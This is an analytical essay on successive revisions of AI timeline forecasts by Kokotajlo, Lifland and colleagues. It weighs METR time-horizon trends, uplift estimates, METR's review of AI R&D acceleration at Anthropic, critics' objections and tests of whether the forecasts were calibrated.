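By August 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2028 to 2029. The change in the December model was much larger. With Lifland's median settings, the April model had forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 if each doubling of the horizon took less time than the last, and in September 2028 if it didn't. The December model forecast one in December 2031.

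The forecast moved five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before it could do all the programming. The earlier forecast did not account for research getting harder as the easy improvements run out, and it contained a programming error. Changes to the time-horizon settings, slower growth in chips and staff, and the limited supply of chips for experiments added about a year each.

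Most of this revision therefore came from repairing the model rather than from news about AI. Lifland had not fully trusted the old model. When it gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, his own median was 2030.

New evidence mattered more in the April 2026 revision. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote that AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. This second change was a matter of judgement, and at four months per doubling it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

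In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, with one subtracted because an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo estimated the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival of the automated coder in May 2028.

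The forecast date depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows well. METR estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2 in one study, but thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would move the date to spring 2030.

| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
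|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

### From 27 hours to a work-year

The trend behind these forecasts has steepened. METR's original data, from 2019 to early 2025, showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, and the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

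A work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times as long as 27 hours, so a 27-hour horizon has to double about 6.2 times to reach it. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 22 months, until about September 2028. At seven months per doubling, it takes 43 months, until the middle of 2030.

The starting point is uncertain too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) noted that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. At 3.6 months per doubling, the ends of that range are 13 months apart. The range was wide partly because the model could already do some of METR's hardest tasks, which is why METR has since added harder ones. Measuring how long people need for such tasks is also expensive. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a measured human time, and the rest had estimates.

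The shape of the curve may matter even more, and the blogger titotal made this a central criticism of the 2025 model. In one version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the curve reached an infinite horizon on a fixed date. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less, AI reaches work-year tasks after 17 months, instead of 22 with a constant doubling time, and tasks of unlimited length after 36.

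titotal objected that the authors had given little reason for choosing this curve, and that it largely decided the result whatever AI could do today. The November figures show the problem. If the horizon were one minute instead of 27 hours, AI would be about 1,600 times further from a work-year. At a steady 3.6 months per doubling, that would delay the date by 38 months. On the accelerating curve it would delay it by only 13.

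The authors' defence is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon has to rise steeply at some point. That may be right, but it doesn't show when. In December 2025 Kokotajlo calculated that replacing his accelerating curve with a steady one would move his forecast for an automated coder from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if the faster recent trend continued. The choice of curve, which titotal had identified as a problem, could therefore affect the forecast more than a year's worth of new data. By August 2026 the authors themselves were calling it one of the method's "huge weaknesses".

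### What a work-year horizon would prove

An AI with a work-year horizon would fail half the tasks of that length. The tasks also tend to be self-contained, with answers that a computer can check. Writing software to a fixed specification for a year is very different from doing so while the client changes the specification and colleagues disagree about what it means. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks involved no cooperation with others and seldom penalized mistakes.

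Companies have started to measure AI on their own work, and the results are much less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The horizon on this kind of work is therefore around three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing some of the software that runs models.

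If the gap stays at a factor of nine, or 3.2 doublings, then at METR's pace AIs would reach any given horizon on real research about 11 months after reaching it on the test tasks. The delay grows if the gap does. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's figures that the gap is widening every month. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* instead puts the gap for typical work inside AI companies at a factor of two or three, and reports no sign of rapid growth. It also reports horizons about 20 times longer on programming tasks especially easy to check than on METR's tasks.

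AI may therefore have a different time horizon for each kind of work. The differences matter most for the step from coder to researcher. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require the kind of judgement that the AI Futures Project calls research taste.

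On the other hand, a company might not need a work-year horizon to automate its programming. A good manager can split a year's project into week-long pieces, and AI may learn to do the same. A work-year horizon would be strong evidence that AI can do long, well-specified programming jobs, but much weaker evidence that it can decide which jobs are worth doing.

### A report from inside Anthropic

The November revision came mainly from a different kind of evidence, METR's 11-week examination of the AI company Anthropic. METR had access to internal data, unreleased models' test scores and about 15 staff. Anthropic's score on a combined index of AI tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's overall judgement that progress had roughly doubled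 in speed, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were close to 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it. 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the figure that *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used for the acceleration due to AI.

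Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had implied under a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. The acceleration put this part of the forecast five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

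They reached 2027 in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it had automated gave late 2027. An estimate based on how much faster staff said they worked gave a later date, mid-2028. They also ran their old model, kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, and got a median of February 2027.

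That last result deserves the least trust. If a model assigned a probability under 4% to what happened, either something unlikely occurred or the model is wrong. Keeping only the simulations that fit what happened assumes the model is right. The authors looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

AI's effect on research, which surprised the forecasters, had looked very different not long before. When they graded *AI 2027* against events in 2025, they judged that reality was moving about 65% as fast as the story. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by their own estimate, AI was speeding up research only 17% as much as they had predicted, and that benchmark scores and data centres had raised the overall figure. By November, AI's effect on research was ahead of the story. Either that effect grew enormously in a short time, or at least one of the estimates was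 badly wrong.

METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the case properly.

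### Critics of the new date

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. He points out that METR ruled out extra computing power for training but not for experiments. Using one published model of research, he calculates that doubling the usual growth rate of computing power for experiments would make progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. He also expects Anthropic to have bought more computing power for experiments, since faster researchers can make use of more experiments.

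Tadepalli finds that, in the same model, AI has to make researchers about seven times faster at their work to speed up overall progress 1.6 times. A company with that speed-up would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team they would give up to keep the latest agents for three months, the median answer was 40%. Tadepalli translates this into individuals working about 1.3 times faster and overall progress moving only 1.10 to 1.12 times faster.

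This is a strong objection to the Anthropic staff polls, in which people reported working up to 12 times faster. METR treated those polls as very weak evidence. But Tadepalli's comparison probably understates AI's total effect, because he says the OpenAI researchers were comparing the newest AI with an older one rather than with no AI. Anthropic's unreleased models may also be more useful than OpenAI's.

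His other argument is about the last milestone, AI that beats experts in every field. Even if AI takes over AI research in 2027, it may lack the data to master law, medicine or management. METR studied the speed of AI research, so its report is little evidence of how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would lead to that milestone. The forecast for 2027 is therefore better supported for a superhuman AI researcher than for the last milestone.

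Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revision but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks people revised their forecasts too little before November, and that anyone who needed METR's report to change their mind had been ignoring months of similar statements from the companies.

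The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation. The AI Futures Project's date is 13 years earlier, but it is for a company replacing its AI researchers, which could happen long before machines did everyone's work. Their forecasts of AI better than any human expert are closer to comparable. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce such AI before 2029, while the AI Futures Project gives 35–65% for something similar before 2028.

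If no such AI exists by the end of 2027, that will favour Erdil's forecast over one that put the chance of one at 50%, by at least 1.6 to 1, which is weak evidence. If such an AI does exist by then, that will favour the 50% forecast by at least 2.5 to 1.

### Sound updating or an unstable forecast?

Forecasters who follow the evidence will sometimes change their dates, so making five revisions in 19 months is not a fault in itself, and there are better ways to judge a forecast than counting its revisions.

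The direction of a forecaster's next revision should be unpredictable, because a forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next month should choose it now. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that private information was pushing him towards earlier dates, and that he expected his next revision to go that way. He wanted to wait until he knew more, but this left his published date later than his own evidence suggested. The next three revisions all went earlier. Three unpredictable changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is only a weak sign that he and his colleagues were revising their dates too slowly.

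Another test is how far the probabilities move. If someone gives an event a probability *p* and updates correctly, the squares of all the later changes, including the last one to 0 or 1, should add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*). Lifland's probabilities for AGI by the end of 2027 were close to 25% in spring 2025, 10% that December and 50% in November 2026. With these round numbers, the two changes so far add up to 0.18, and the final one from 50% will add 0.25. The total of 0.43 is more than twice the average for a forecast that starts at 25%, which is about 0.19. A single forecast can exceed the average through bad luck, but a forecaster who did so regularly would be overreacting.

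The April revision followed measurements of new AI models, which is a good reason to change a forecast. The December revision mostly corrected the forecasters' own mistakes, and it moved the date by three to five years, more than any new evidence had by then. People who find errors that large should expect to find more, and Lifland does allow for this. In December 2025 his 80% range for an automated coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Even in August it ran from June 2027 to 2070.

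Ranges that wide are awkward for news reports but useful for planning. Suppose a government needs three years to train inspectors for AI companies and wants them ready when an automated coder arrives. Lifland's median was too unstable to plan on, since the government would start in 2029 based on the first forecast of 2026 and in 2027 based on the ones that followed. Either date would be too late if AI replaces researchers in 2027. The early end of the range hardly moved, and a government that saw a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027 might have started immediately.

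The latest forecast can be checked soon, but people may still argue about the result. It assumes no deliberate slowdown, but Anthropic's chief executive has called for one, with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). If the companies do slow down and the predicted date is missed, the forecast will be as hard to judge as Goertzel's conditional ten-year forecast.

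The milestone is defined by a choice between a company's AI and all its human researchers, which no company is likely to face. But OpenAI has asked its researchers a similar question in a survey, and could ask it again. If they still wouldn't give up more than 40% of their team at the end of 2027, it would be hard to argue that OpenAI had a superhuman AI researcher.
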